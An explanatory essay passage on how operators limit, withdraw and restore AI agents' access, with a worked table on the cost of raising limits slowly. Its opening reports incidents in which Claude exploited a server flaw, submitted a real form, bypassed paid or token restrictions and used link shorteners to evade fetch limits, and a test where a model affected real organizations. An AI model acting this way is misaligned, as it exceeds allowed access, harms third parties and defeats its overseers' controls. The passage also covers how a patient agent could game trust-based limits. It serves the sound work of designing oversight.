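Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of misconduct by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved the websites of U.S. government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

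Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Internet access is no longer standard in those tests.

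Withdrawing access prevents further harm of the same kind, but it doesn't undo a form that Claude has already submitted. It also leaves evaluators with only simulated websites for testing. A model may behave differently there, which makes it harder to know when access would be safe to restore.

The link-shortening case shows why an operator should limit what an agent's actions do as well as which tools it may use. A program that checks only the address the agent requested can miss a harmful shortened link. To enforce the limit, the program has to check where the link leads.

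A withdrawal of access also has to apply to actions already under way. In Shajari's example, a trading system approves an agent's order under version 41 of the agent's limits and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to lower the limits, which creates version 42. A final check then rejects the order because its approval is out of date, and the agent has to apply again. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, Tomašev and colleagues would also revoke the permissions it had passed on to other agents.

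Before restoring an agent's access after misconduct, the operator should find out why the misconduct happened and test whether the cause has been fixed. If access returns automatically after ten clean weeks, a patient agent can regain it by behaving well for that long, even if the cause remains.

### What withheld access costs

Raising limits slowly also reduces how much useful work the owner gets from the agent. Suppose the agent from the earlier example earns its owner 5% of its limit at each stage, and the owner does not plan to replace it. The table compares three ways of giving it access to $10,000.

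| Access | Earnings from an honest agent over 48 stages | Earnings before a patient agent takes $10,000 | Owner's net loss to the patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 from the start | $24,000 | None | $10,000 |
| Rising 25% a stage from $1,000 | $20,600 | $2,100 | $7,900 |
| Rising 5% a stage from $1,000 | $9,400 | $9,400 | $600 |

The slow rise makes the patient agent earn the owner almost as much as it later takes, because the net-benefit rule lets the limit grow no faster than the owner's accumulated profit. It doesn't expose the agent, and the owner still needs to cap the limit at a loss she can bear.

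But with an honest agent, the slow rise costs the owner about $11,200 more than the fast one. On these figures, the slow rise is better only if she thinks the agent is more than about 60% likely to be a patient thief. It may be worthwhile at lower odds if she also fears costly mistakes, since it gives her more time to find them while the limit is low.

An owner can get more work from an agent by raising some limits faster than others. Wang and colleagues argue that users need options between approving every step and letting an agent finish the whole job alone. For example, an agent could edit 10,000 files on its first day if it worked on a copy and the owner kept the originals, while its limit on irreversible payments stayed at $1,000. Mohammadi found a similar advantage in a simulation that mixed refundable and final purchases. Agents completed 1.8 times as much business by value when each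 purchase counted against their budget by the loss it could cause instead of its full price. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the purchases differed less in how much the company could recover.
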